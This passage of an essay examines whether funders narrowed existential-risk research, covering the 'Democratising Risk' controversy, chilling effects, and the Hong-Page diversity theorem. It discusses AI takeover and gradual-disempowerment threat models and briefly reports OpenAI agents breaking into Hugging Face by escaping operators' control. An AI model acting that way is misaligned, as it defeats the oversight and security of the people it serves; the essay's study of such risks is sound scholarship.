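Cremer answered that the paper listed questions the techno-utopian approach had left open, as a research agenda would, and did not argue against the approach. She said a critique of a whole framework had to be broad. She did not deny that people had made a case for differential technological development, but said that hardly any peer-reviewed research supported it. She again complained of a double standard, since nobody expected the field's classic texts to answer every possible objection. She added that Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked for the paper to be narrowed to one of its topics and also widened into a comparison with the alternatives, and that no paper could do both.

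Hudson replied that the request had been only for answers to the obvious objections, and that pointing out unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions is a way of arguing against something. Hudson has the stronger argument. Authors who call a question open should give their readers the best existing answers, even if those appeared only on a forum. Cremer may be right that the field's favourite texts would fail the same test, but that is a reason to criticise those texts as well.

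Besides the charge that the authors had misread Bostrom, other readers raised more specific objections. One could not see how the authors' sympathy for halting some technologies fitted with their distrust of strong global governance. The United States, China and Russia would each have to give up an economic and military advantage, which is hard to imagine without some authority or agreement above them all. This is a good objection, and anyone who proposes a moratorium on a technology has to answer it.

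Another objection concerned tiny probabilities. Cremer and Kemp criticised the field for letting minute chances of enormous outcomes dominate its decisions. The commenter replied that Bostrom and others in the same camp had been the first to raise this problem in academic journals, and had since worked on it more than anyone. The remedy in the paper, which was to ignore probabilities below some threshold, has awkward results of its own. In most American states the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is below one in ten million, so a threshold above that would tell people there to stay at home. (Another reader was willing to accept that conclusion.)

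None of these critics thought the paper should have stayed unpublished. Hudson wrote that it fell within acceptable limits and did not justify withdrawing anyone's funding. Another reader, who rejected many of its claims, could not understand why people had advised against publishing it. The paper's faults can explain why reviewers were critical, and perhaps why some were exasperated, but not why anyone would have tried to stop its publication, if anyone did.

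### Torres and the early draft

Some time after the post appeared, Émile P. Torres, who co-wrote the field's history with Beard, revealed on Twitter that they had worked on *Democratising Risk*. Torres had by then become one of longtermism's fiercest opponents. The forum had banned them, and several people in the movement had accused them of harassment. Torres rejects such accusations in *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*.

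One commenter called the omission of Torres's role from both the paper and the post extremely deceptive. The omission mattered because Cremer had asked readers to judge how fairly a community had treated the manuscript, and they might have excused a reviewer for taking offence at a text by someone who had publicly attacked the reviewer's colleagues. Cremer also listed "Do you hate longtermism?" among the reviewers' questions she answered, and replied that she and Kemp were both longtermists. This was true of the two named authors, but readers who knew about Torres might have found the question less paranoid.

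Torres's critics and Cremer disagree about when Torres stopped working on the paper. The commenter who raised the matter thought Torres had co-written the second-to-last version. Cremer says Torres and Kemp wrote a very early draft and invited her to join them in December 2020. She thought the arguments were promising but wanted to rewrite both the content and the tone. Torres then published large parts of the draft as a short book, which surprised Cremer and Kemp. In video calls, the three agreed to remove Torres's sections and to cite the book where the paper drew on it.

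Cremer also says that the reviewers whose behaviour she described knew nothing about the early collaboration. If so, Torres's name cannot have caused their hostility, though passages or a tone that survived from the first draft might have. Comparing the paper with the short book would give some idea of how much survived, and the dated drafts would show exactly how much.

By early 2021, Cremer wrote, people in the movement had started to discount anything with Torres's name on it, and this was one factor in the decision to end the co-authorship. She and Kemp had also considered adding respected members of the movement as co-authors to gain credibility, but decided against it. By her own account, then, she changed how the work was presented to avoid a bad reception, which is a small case of the behaviour she was complaining about, although she was worried about readers rather than funders.

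If the final paper contained none of Torres's writing and Torres agreed to the split, listing two authors is defensible. Leaving Torres's role out of the post is harder to defend, because the manuscript's history bore directly on what she was asking readers to believe. One reader thought that hiding Torres's role was wrong but that threats over funding would be just as bad whoever had written the paper. This is true if the threats occurred, but the main evidence for them is the authors' own word, and a reader who thinks the authors withheld something relevant will reasonably trust them a little less.

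### Fear without retaliation

A chilling effect occurs when a researcher withholds or softens a criticism because she expects to be penalized for publishing it. This can happen even if nobody is willing to impose the penalty. The funders' replies were about how they would behave, not whether researchers were afraid. Such replies could reduce a chilling effect only if frightened researchers believed them. The replies were not evidence that those researchers had never been afraid.

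Suppose a research centre gets 60% of its income from one funder. A staff member has written a paper criticising that funder, and the director thinks there is a 5% chance that the funder will withdraw because of it. The expected loss is 5% of 60%, or 3% of the centre's income. If the centre's income is £2 million a year, that is £60,000, enough to employ a junior researcher.

Suppose also that the paper would bring the centre benefits worth 1% of its income, through a better reputation and perhaps a new donor. The director will want to stop the paper, although the funder may never have thought of retaliating. If *p* is the feared chance of losing the funder, *s* is the share of income it supplies and *b* is the benefit of publishing, also as a share of income, the centre stays silent when

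*p* × *s* > *b*.

With these figures, the director would approve the paper only if the feared chance fell below 1.7%. If a public denial halves the director's fear, from 5% to 2.5%, the expected loss is still 1.5% of income and the paper remains unpublished. Finding other donors would work better. If the funder supplied only 15% of the income, the expected loss at the original level of fear would be 0.75%, and the director would approve the paper even without believing the denial.

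Publishing probably feels riskier than the calculation suggests. The calculation treats a small chance of losing 60% of the income as equivalent to a certain loss of 3%, but a centre can survive losing 3% and might not survive losing 60%. Whoever writes a critical paper also gets most of the credit for it, while colleagues share the loss. This may be why Cremer met resistance from senior scholars, who are often responsible for other people's salaries.

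It is hard to say how much a denial should reduce the fear, because a funder who intended to punish critics would probably deny it too. A public promise is more credible than a private one because breaking it would be embarrassing, but a funder could break it unnoticed by judging the critic's next proposal to be weak.

Researchers can learn more from what happens to the first people who speak up. Suppose a vindictive funder always cuts off its critics, but outsiders recognise the punishment only half the time because a refusal can look like a judgement of quality. After one critic has published without visible punishment, the chance that the funder is vindictive should fall from 5% to 2.6%. After two, it should be 1.3%, which is low enough for the director. If outsiders recognised only one punishment in ten, it would take eleven such critics before the chance was low enough. Funders who explain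 their refusals make punishment easier to recognise, so unfounded fear fades faster. But if everyone waits for someone else to go first, nobody learns anything, and a tolerant funder may conclude from the silence that it has no critics.

Cremer hoped to be one of those first cases and to show others who had something to say that "it's not so bad". After publication, she wrote that people in the movement had so far been kind to her. She also recalled that FTX's philanthropists had been interested in funding work she cared about, including some on how groups reason. Kemp was still at CSER in January 2023, a year after the paper. The next month, both authors discussed the paper on the podcast Critiques of EA, in the episode *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023). By then, Cremer described herself as someone outside the movement who commented on it.

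Nothing in this record suggests retaliation, but it is weak evidence that critics are safe. Cremer's accounts don't list the grants that she or Kemp applied for, and a funder can't refuse a critic who has stopped applying. Fame may also have protected them, because a foundation that cut off the two best-known critics of its influence would have seemed to prove them right. An unknown doctoral student who wrote the same paper would not have that protection.

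### The missing examples

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, the forum post *Doing EA Better* raised the question of how many papers are written but never published. About ten people, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote the post under a pseudonym. It ran to more than 20,000 words and argued that people in effective altruism were afraid to publish deep criticism of the movement.

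A critic of the post asked for examples other than Cremer and Kemp, who had used their own names. He wanted to know which major critiques people had published under pseudonyms and whose career had suffered. He had once argued that most of the movement's spending had gone to causes that were far from the best, and people had rewarded him because they thought his arguments were good. The group replied that there were few examples because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. They offered as examples their own post and comments beneath it from people who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing funding.

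The critic found this circular, because the group had chosen to write under a pseudonym and then cited that choice as evidence that people have to. He also said he had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp had been received as they described. That is too strong, because a first-hand account is evidence even when nobody has confirmed it. But he was right that the group's reply alone proves nothing, since the list could be empty whether everybody in the field was afraid or nobody was.

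His own examples are also weak evidence because they are all critiques that people did publish, and any such list would omit the ones that worried their authors most. The group added that he was well known and close to the movement's mainstream, and conceded that they had neglected seniority in describing which criticism was risky. This narrows their claim to criticism by people without standing. Against this, he cited a teenager who had won generous rewards for criticising the movement's views on economic growth, and a popular recent post, by authors he had never heard of, that used interest rates to question the movement's forecasts about AI. But neither was a call for funders to give up control of their money. That leaves the narrower claim that junior people are afraid to criticise how funders use their power, and neither side produced evidence that settles it.

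Some of the evidence comes from people who wrote to Cremer privately. *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, a forum discussion of her Vox essay, repeats a remark by one of them, who compared the movement to "a weird ideological cartel" where disagreeing with those in power was a waste of time. But people who contact a famous critic are unlikely to be typical. This person also described disagreement as futile, which is different from fearing a penalty, so the remark does not describe a chilling effect and a funder would need to respond to it differently.

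A survey could reach people who would never write to Cremer. But researchers might not admit to self-censorship even in a survey that promised anonymity, especially in a field so small that a few details identify a person. A list experiment can estimate how common self-censorship is without anyone having to admit to it. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have withheld a criticism because it might cost me funding." If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, an estimated 30% of respondents have withheld a criticism for this reason. However, with 100 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 58%.

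Another approach is to follow people who stop needing the money, for instance because they take a permanent post elsewhere. If they then begin to publish criticisms, and dated notes show they already held those views before the move, fear is a plausible explanation for the delay. The notes would matter because some people will have changed their minds after leaving, or left because they were angry.

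Suppressed work does leave examples, contrary to what the group claimed. *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions with comments from more than 20 people, and if Cremer and Kemp had given up at version 27, most of that material would still exist. Abandoned papers will also have left drafts, emails and colleagues who remember reading them. Someone trusted by both sides and independent of the funders could collect such drafts in confidence and publish only how many there were and why their authors gave up. If outside referees also judged the drafts without knowing who wrote them, we would learn whether fear had kept good criticism from being published or had mostly stopped papers that their authors were right to drop.

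## Which AI risk views get studied

The fourth premise of the funding argument is that researchers study a narrower range of views on AI risk than they would under other funders. Abandoned drafts could show what researchers were afraid to publish, but published work is easier to examine. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp thought researchers gave more attention to single hazards that could kill everyone than to the social weaknesses that turn a setback into a disaster. They also thought researchers preferred steering technology to stopping it. Both claims can be checked against later work, though a narrow field would not by itself show that funders had narrowed it.

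### One hazard or many causes

In *The Precipice*, Ord separates direct risks, which could themselves destroy humanity's potential, from risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely. He prioritizes the direct risks. Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands society well enough to make this distinction. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors might recover, or they might be too weak to survive the next disaster, and historians can't yet say whether a single catastrophe can permanently change humanity's course.

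These critics also think that asking whether a hazard could kill everyone rewards speculation. Climate measurements limit the scenarios researchers can propose for global warming. Nobody could measure a superintelligent machine, so nobody could rule out ways it might kill everyone, and AI ranked above climate change as a risk. Ord himself wrote that the case for AI was the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

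This complaint is only partly fair, because ignorance can be a good reason for concern. Suppose scientists know that one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. They understand a second hazard poorly, and think there is a 95% chance that it is harmless and a 5% chance that it carries a 1 in 10 risk of extinction. The second hazard's overall risk is then 1 in 200, fifty times that of the first. But this result depends on the 5%, which is a guess, and people who have chosen to work on a hazard may guess high.

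Cremer and Kemp prefer a model from climate science and disaster research that divides risk into four parts. The hazard is the harmful event or process. Exposure covers the people and things in its way, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. The response is what people do about it, which can make matters worse. On this model, a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit fragile infrastructure that much of the world relied on, but a researcher who ranks volcanoes by size would overlook it.

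The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a scenario that shows how the model applies to AI. In 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, automated trading has made markets unstable, and fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. The blackouts crash the markets, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts then grow into wars. The table sorts the scenario into the four parts and adds a possible remedy for each.

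| Part of the risk | In the scenario | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI systems attack the power grids | Safeguards that stop AI systems from helping with attacks |
| Exposure | Hospitals, banks and telephones depend on those grids | Local power supplies that work when the grid fails |
| Vulnerability | Markets are unstable and people distrust what they hear | Limits on automated trading, and news that people can verify |
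| Response | Governments fail to cooperate and some go to war | Agreements on how to investigate attacks and share repair crews |

A hazard-centred researcher works mainly on the first row and can miss increases in risk that come from the others. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) write that global catastrophes tend to combine an event that starts the trouble, a systemic collapse that spreads it and a failure to take adequate steps against it. Suppose the attack has a 10% chance of happening, an attack has a 20% chance of causing a wider collapse, and governments have a 10% chance of failing to contain a collapse. The chance of catastrophe is the product of these figures, 0.2%. If years of job losses and propaganda raise the last two figures to 40% and 30%, the chance rises sixfold to 1.2%,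 but anyone who tracked only attacks would see no change.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and observed that most studies treat threats as distinct. This supports the first complaint, but the sample favours such studies. The chance of one kind of event is much easier to quantify than the chance of several failures combining, so a review of quantified claims will find a larger share of hazard-centred work than a review of the whole field. Beard and colleagues also defend quantifying risks, because people choosing between projects need some way to compare them.

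### Steering technology or stopping it

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Ord later recommended it too. It appeals to people who think somebody will eventually build any useful technology, because they can still hope to influence the order in which inventions arrive.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and a defence against it in 2050, and each year between the two carries a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of a disaster over those ten years is nearly 10%. It falls to about 5% if researchers finish the defence five years early, or if governments keep the technology off the market until 2045. In this simple case, steering research towards the defence and imposing a moratorium on the technology reduce the risk equally, so the choice between them depends on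 which is easier.

Cremer and Kemp question the assumption that steering technology is easier than banning it. Steering requires knowing years ahead which inventions will be dangerous, then speeding up some and slowing down others all over the world, even though many of them depend on one another. A ban looks simpler. They suspect the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along its own path whatever people decide. Their counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. States can therefore agree to give up a military technology. The example is a weaker guide to AI, because companies expect to make large profits from AI, and there was no such commercial incentive to lengthen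 the monsoon.

In AI, the defence is hard to separate from the danger. Researchers may need capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case a moratorium would delay the defence too. But techniques that make an AI system follow instructions also make it a better product, which attracts investment and may bring more dangerous systems sooner. Anyone who funds safety research to steer AI development has to show that it protects people faster than it helps companies build those systems.

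Ord argues against giving up technological progress altogether, because natural risks such as asteroids would then eventually destroy humanity. His best guess for those risks is at most 0.05% per century. At that rate, the chance of extinction would take about 140,000 years to reach one half, and a 50-year moratorium would add 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. By comparison, he estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the coming century at 1 in 6. His argument is a good objection to a permanent stop but barely counts against a moratorium of a few decades. Cremer and Kemp add that people could build defences against asteroids and volcanoes without also developing every dangerous technology.

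Cremer and Kemp point out an apparent inconsistency in a note. Existential risk researchers are often willing to stop or delay dangerous biology, such as gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study it, but they rarely proposed stopping AI. Bans may be more feasible in biology, though Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument that they are. They suggest that researchers may instead decline to stop AI because they want it, since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and these experiments are not.

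Feasibility plausibly matters. The American government paused its funding for some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017, but private companies pay for most AI development, so nobody can halt it by withholding a grant. Better evidence about the danger doesn't explain the difference. Beard and colleagues report that two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from gain-of-function experiments, and their figures differed by a factor of more than ten million. The suspicion about motives may still be partly right, but it wouldn't prove much about transhumanism, because many people who don't want to upload their minds want AI to cure diseases or make them rich.

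### Calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's four main centres, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to last at least six months so that the laboratories could agree on safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed. After that, critics could no longer fairly say that the field refused to consider stopping, although the institute had asked only for a short pause to help steer AI development, not for an end to it.

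The letter fits the funding argument better than it first appears to. If a dominant funder narrows a field, one would expect dissent to come from people with their own money. The institute's best-known large donors were Musk and Buterin, so it did not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna the way many other organisations did. But a single letter can't establish that pattern, and many of its signatories had never needed a grant from anyone in the field.

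Tallinn's fund provides more direct evidence of what a donor will tolerate. Twelve people evaluated applications to its 2025 round, six of them on the main track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). At least two of those six came from an organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence: Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called a draft of *Democratising Risk* polemical, was also on the main track. However, the whole round came to less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave for AI safety that year.

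PauseAI US, which Coefficient has refused to fund, was also disappointed by Tallinn's fund. It told potential donors on Manifund that the fund's main round "did us dirty". The fund's decision would suggest that Coefficient could have refused a group that campaigns for a halt without being hostile to the idea, but only if Soares or Bourgon, who want a halt themselves, took part in that round.

People who called in 2026 for pacing AI development expect it to continue, so their position is closer to differential technological development than to a ban. Calls of either kind are weak evidence about what the field studies, because signing a letter takes far less effort than spending three years working out how governments could verify that nobody was secretly training a forbidden system. A better test would compare grants for that kind of work with grants for making AI systems safer, and see whether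 the gap narrowed after 2023.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

Kasirzadeh argues that researchers have concentrated on what she calls decisive risk, an abrupt event in which a superintelligent system wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She illustrates this with a blackout scenario in which no single system is powerful enough to take over the world. Researchers usually treat most of the harms that lead to the collapse as ethical or social problems and leave them to other specialists.

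One of the two objections she answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered. The scenario includes no reason why survivors could never rebuild, so the global catastrophe it describes may or may not be existential.

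The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs as they do in finance. They would first need to know how much disruption is too much, but she leaves those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, almost any series of disruptions could count as the start of an accumulative catastrophe.

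A year later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a slow route that needs no triggering event. Its argument starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on human workers and customers. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. People can also vote, strike and boycott, but these powers are strongest while others need their cooperation.

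Now suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, so even reluctant managers hand over decisions.
2. Money stops flowing mainly to workers, who lose their influence as customers.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse the earlier steps.

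The harm Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone planning it, and every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked. If they are right, methods for making a single system obey its designers would not solve the problem, and a field that funded only such methods could fail to prevent the harm even if all its research succeeded.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they no longer decide where the economy is going. Citing Ord, Kulveit and colleagues count even this prosperous version as an enormous loss of human potential. It would hardly count as a risk under a definition limited to death and collapse. This slow risk qualifies as existential under the broad, value-laden definitions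 that Cremer and Kemp wanted to keep separate from the study of catastrophe.

Slow AI risk had been discussed before 2025, as Kulveit and colleagues make clear. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a scenario in which evolutionary development gradually erodes our core values. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which machines get ever better at pursuing whatever people can measure. Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch also helped to set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so at least one person who took slow risk very seriously had close ties to a funder in the field. Still, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh all say that sudden takeover dominated the discussion, and the later paper lists deliberate misuse alongside it. None of them counted papers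 to support this, and anyone who introduces a new idea has an incentive to stress how neglected it was.

These two papers could count for or against the premise, depending on who paid for them. If the field's usual funders did, they were supporting views outside the standard picture. If the money came from elsewhere, the papers show only that other sources exist. Neither paper's acknowledgements name a funder. Since theoretical work costs little beyond researchers' time, their employers are the next best clue. Kasirzadeh is at Carnegie Mellon University. *Gradual Disempowerment* was written by researchers from universities in Prague, Montreal and Toronto, a British government research agency, the forecasting platform Metaculus and two smaller organisations. A single donor probably couldn't have stopped a paper by such a mixed group. But universities and non-profits also take philanthropic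 grants, so the field's usual funders may still have supported some of these researchers.

There are other signs that the field's insiders welcomed the idea. Kulveit and colleagues thank Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote one of the field's definitions of existential catastrophe, for helpful conversations. In 2025 Tallinn's fund had a separate Fairness Track, and Kasirzadeh was one of its three evaluators. A funder who wanted to exclude people with her views is unlikely to have asked her to help choose the grants. But her paper had already been public for a year, so we can't infer from the appointment how easily she could have found money for it beforehand.

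Other researchers soon took up the subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control, which runs from more capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society integrates AI and supports people, a very different approach from looking for one lethal hazard. By August 2026 the idea was established enough to attract a detailed critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). It treats such scenarios as a new class and finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

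If the critique is right, researchers now consider more ways AI might do harm but have kept the determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticized. *Gradual Disempowerment* fits this critique. It proposes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but predicts that measures limiting AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose ground to countries that don't.

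### Three studies of the field

A few papers can show that a view exists but not how common it is. Three studies have looked at AI safety research more broadly, each with a different method.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and documents to examine four activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It describes a community built on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk research, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might meet an argument on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, and then enter a competition whose judges accept it too. Of the three studies, this one is the most relevant to the funding argument, because donors pay for much of the advice and the prizes. But it covers only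 one community, and without a similar community that had other funders for comparison, it can't show whether the money narrowed people's views or went to people who already agreed.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, seems to suggest the opposite. It covers several hundred papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and finds a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems. Some of this work concerns robustness, which means getting a system to behave properly even when someone feeds it misleading inputs. Much of this research has no connection with extinction, so equating AI safety with existential risk leaves out a large part of the subject.

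This breadth doesn't refute Cremer and Kemp's critique, which was about people who study existential risk. An engineer who makes image recognition more reliable may never have heard of Open Philanthropy. A review of mostly peer-reviewed papers will also miss many of the forum posts and reports in which the existential risk community develops its ideas. The narrow community that Ahmed and colleagues describe could have written part of the broad literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found.

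In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. The links between the fields were also fragile, since about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of them.

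Whether the 80% figure indicates separation depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If safety and ethics researchers were equally numerous and chose their co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one group. If one group made up 90% of the researchers, random choice would keep 82% within a group, so 80% would not be a sign of separation. The concentration of links in a few papers is therefore more informative. It suggests that a handful of people carry ideas between the fields, and that this exchange could stop if they moved on.

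A gap between two fields doesn't show that either one is narrow, since safety researchers could disagree widely among themselves and still never write a paper with an ethicist. Co-authorship records show who worked together but not who funded them, so they can't link the gap to funding. Someone could add the funders named in each paper's acknowledgements and check whether researchers cluster by funder more than their subjects would predict. One difficulty is that some papers name no funder, including the two on slow risk.

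### Whether the evidence came first

The field may concentrate on certain AI risks simply because the evidence for them grew. If so, the fourth premise would be false even if the field were narrow.

The order of events counts against this explanation for the early years. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had already given most of its catastrophic risk funding to work on AI, only a year after Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book. According to Cremer and Kemp, his estimate of that risk relied on a survey of machine learning researchers, who had no superintelligent system to examine either. Funders were acting on an argument about what such machines might do and how few people were working on the problem. People can be right to act on an argument before there is evidence, and funders may have found this one convincing for the same reasons researchers did. In that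 case, though, the two groups agreed because they accepted the same argument, with little evidence behind it.

By 2026 the explanation is much stronger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did what had been only a thought experiment a few years earlier. A donor who had never heard of longtermism could read about the incident and decide to fund research on controlling such systems. The incident supports work on AI that escapes its operators' control, but it provides much less evidence about whether people will slowly lose their economic and political influence to systems that follow instructions.

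Beard and colleagues found that existential risk researchers often repeated figures from badly applied methods when sounder estimates were available. One widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt was higher than most others, and many volcanologists thought it pessimistic. Funding is unlikely to explain this, since no large donor had made volcanoes a priority. Some of the field's weak claims about AI may also come from carelessness.

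Funders also help determine which risks researchers find evidence for. Researchers who test AI systems for deception will sometimes find it. Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting gradual disempowerment by measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws are becoming. If hardly anyone pays for such measurements, evidence for slow risk will remain scarce whether or not the risk is real.

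Suppose two dangers are equally serious, but funders pay 90 teams to study one and 10 to study the other. If each team has a 30% chance of finding something alarming in a given year, the first group will produce about 27 alarming results and the second about 3. A funder who only counts results will think there is nine times as much evidence for the first danger, and may give even more money to studying it. If the funder divided the results by the number of teams, the rate would be the same for both dangers, but this requires teams to report when they find nothing.

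## Epistemic diversity and whether it improves the answers

Even if funders have narrowed the range of AI risks that researchers study, this may not have harmed the field. The fifth premise of the funding argument is that narrowness makes the field's conclusions less reliable or less legitimate. Cremer and Kemp make both claims, and they base the claim about reliability on a mathematical theorem about groups of problem solvers.

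### Kinds of diversity

Researchers can differ in who they are, what they studied, how they work and what they value. People call all of these "diversity", but a group can have one kind without the others. A panel of six people from six countries, half of them women, has only demographic diversity if all six trained as analytic philosophers, estimate risks by surveying experts and believe in total utilitarianism. Six Englishmen who went to the same school and became a volcanologist, a historian, a lawyer, a computer scientist, an epidemiologist and an engineer would bring six disciplines to a panel, and probably as many methods. But if all six thought extinction would be bad only because of the people it killed, they would have no moral diversity on that question.

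Cremer and Kemp think the field is too uniform in nearly every respect, including income, class, ideology, nationality and religion. They single out professional background, because analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. Hiring anthropologists would widen the range of professional backgrounds but might leave the field just as wealthy and secular.

The theorem they rely on concerns a narrower kind of diversity. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, distinguish "identity diversity", such as differences of ethnicity or gender, from "functional diversity", or differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They think identity diversity plausibly influences functional diversity, but their result is only about functional diversity. They also warn that groups with diverse identities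 often have more conflict and less trust.

### Better answers and a say in the decision

One reason to want a more varied field is to get better answers, and another is to give the people whose lives are at stake a say. Suppose engineers have calculated exactly how likely a dam is to burst. The villagers below can't improve the figure. They have a strong claim to help decide whether to accept the risk, but that claim gives them no reason to vote on the figure itself.

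Cremer and Kemp give both reasons and add a third, that democracies limit harm because voters rarely tolerate policies that could kill many of them. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war. Like the first reason, the third is about results, but it concerns who holds power rather than what researchers believe.

The villagers' claim and the argument about harm give little direct support for changing who receives research grants, because a field with more disciplines would still be a small group making recommendations about everybody's future. Funding matters indirectly, since citizens can't choose a policy that nobody has worked out. But the case for diversity in research depends mostly on whether it improves the answers.

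### The theorem

Hong and Page imagine people searching for the best solution to a problem. Every possible solution has a value, and one is better than all the rest. Each searcher starts from some solution, improves on it if she can, and stops when she gets stuck. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. No searcher ever makes a solution worse.
2. The problem is hard, so no searcher finds the best solution from every starting point.
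3. Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one searcher can improve on it.
4. One searcher does better on average than any other.

Searchers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. One group is drawn at random, and another of the same size consists of the best searchers from a larger pool drawn separately. Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a group size and a pool size for which the random group does better.

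The table uses a small example to show why the result holds. Four solutions are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the table gives where each of three searchers ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Ann is the best searcher, but she can get stuck at 50. A hundred Anns would all get stuck in the same place, so as a team they still average 75. Ann and Ben together always reach 100, because he gets her past 50 and she gets him past 75. Cal has the same average as Ben but adds nothing to Ann, since he gets stuck wherever she does. A newcomer's value to a team depends on whether she can make progress where the others can't, which can't be judged from her own score.

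Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the teams contained no copies. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 on a circle and gave each searcher three step sizes to try, none longer than twelve. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best searchers averaged 92.56, while teams of ten random searchers averaged 94.53. With teams of twenty, the random team's lead fell from about 2 points to 1, because the larger team of top searchers was more varied. The searchers were also close in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random gave up little individual ability.

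### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The third condition of the formal version requires only that some searcher will move to a different solution. If two solutions have the same value, a searcher can move between them without improving anything, and the theorem can fail. The theorem holds if no two solutions are equally good, but then, she wrote, its conclusion adds little to its assumptions. The whole pool of searchers can always find the best solution and the top searcher can't, so it follows directly that the pool does better.

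She also objected to the use of copies. In her example, each face of a die stands for one of six searchers, and each roll selects one. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include the top searcher well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" will be fifty copies of that searcher. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty talented people would divide up the work.

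Page replied that her counterexample was mistaken because it broke a condition he said he had specified in his book. The condition is that for any solution short of the best, some share of the searchers can find a better one. When it holds, ties between solutions do not undermine the result. He and Hong had already conceded in 2004 that a top group of identical searchers was an artifact of assuming a finite number of solutions. In a more general version, they wrote, the best searchers are similar but not identical.

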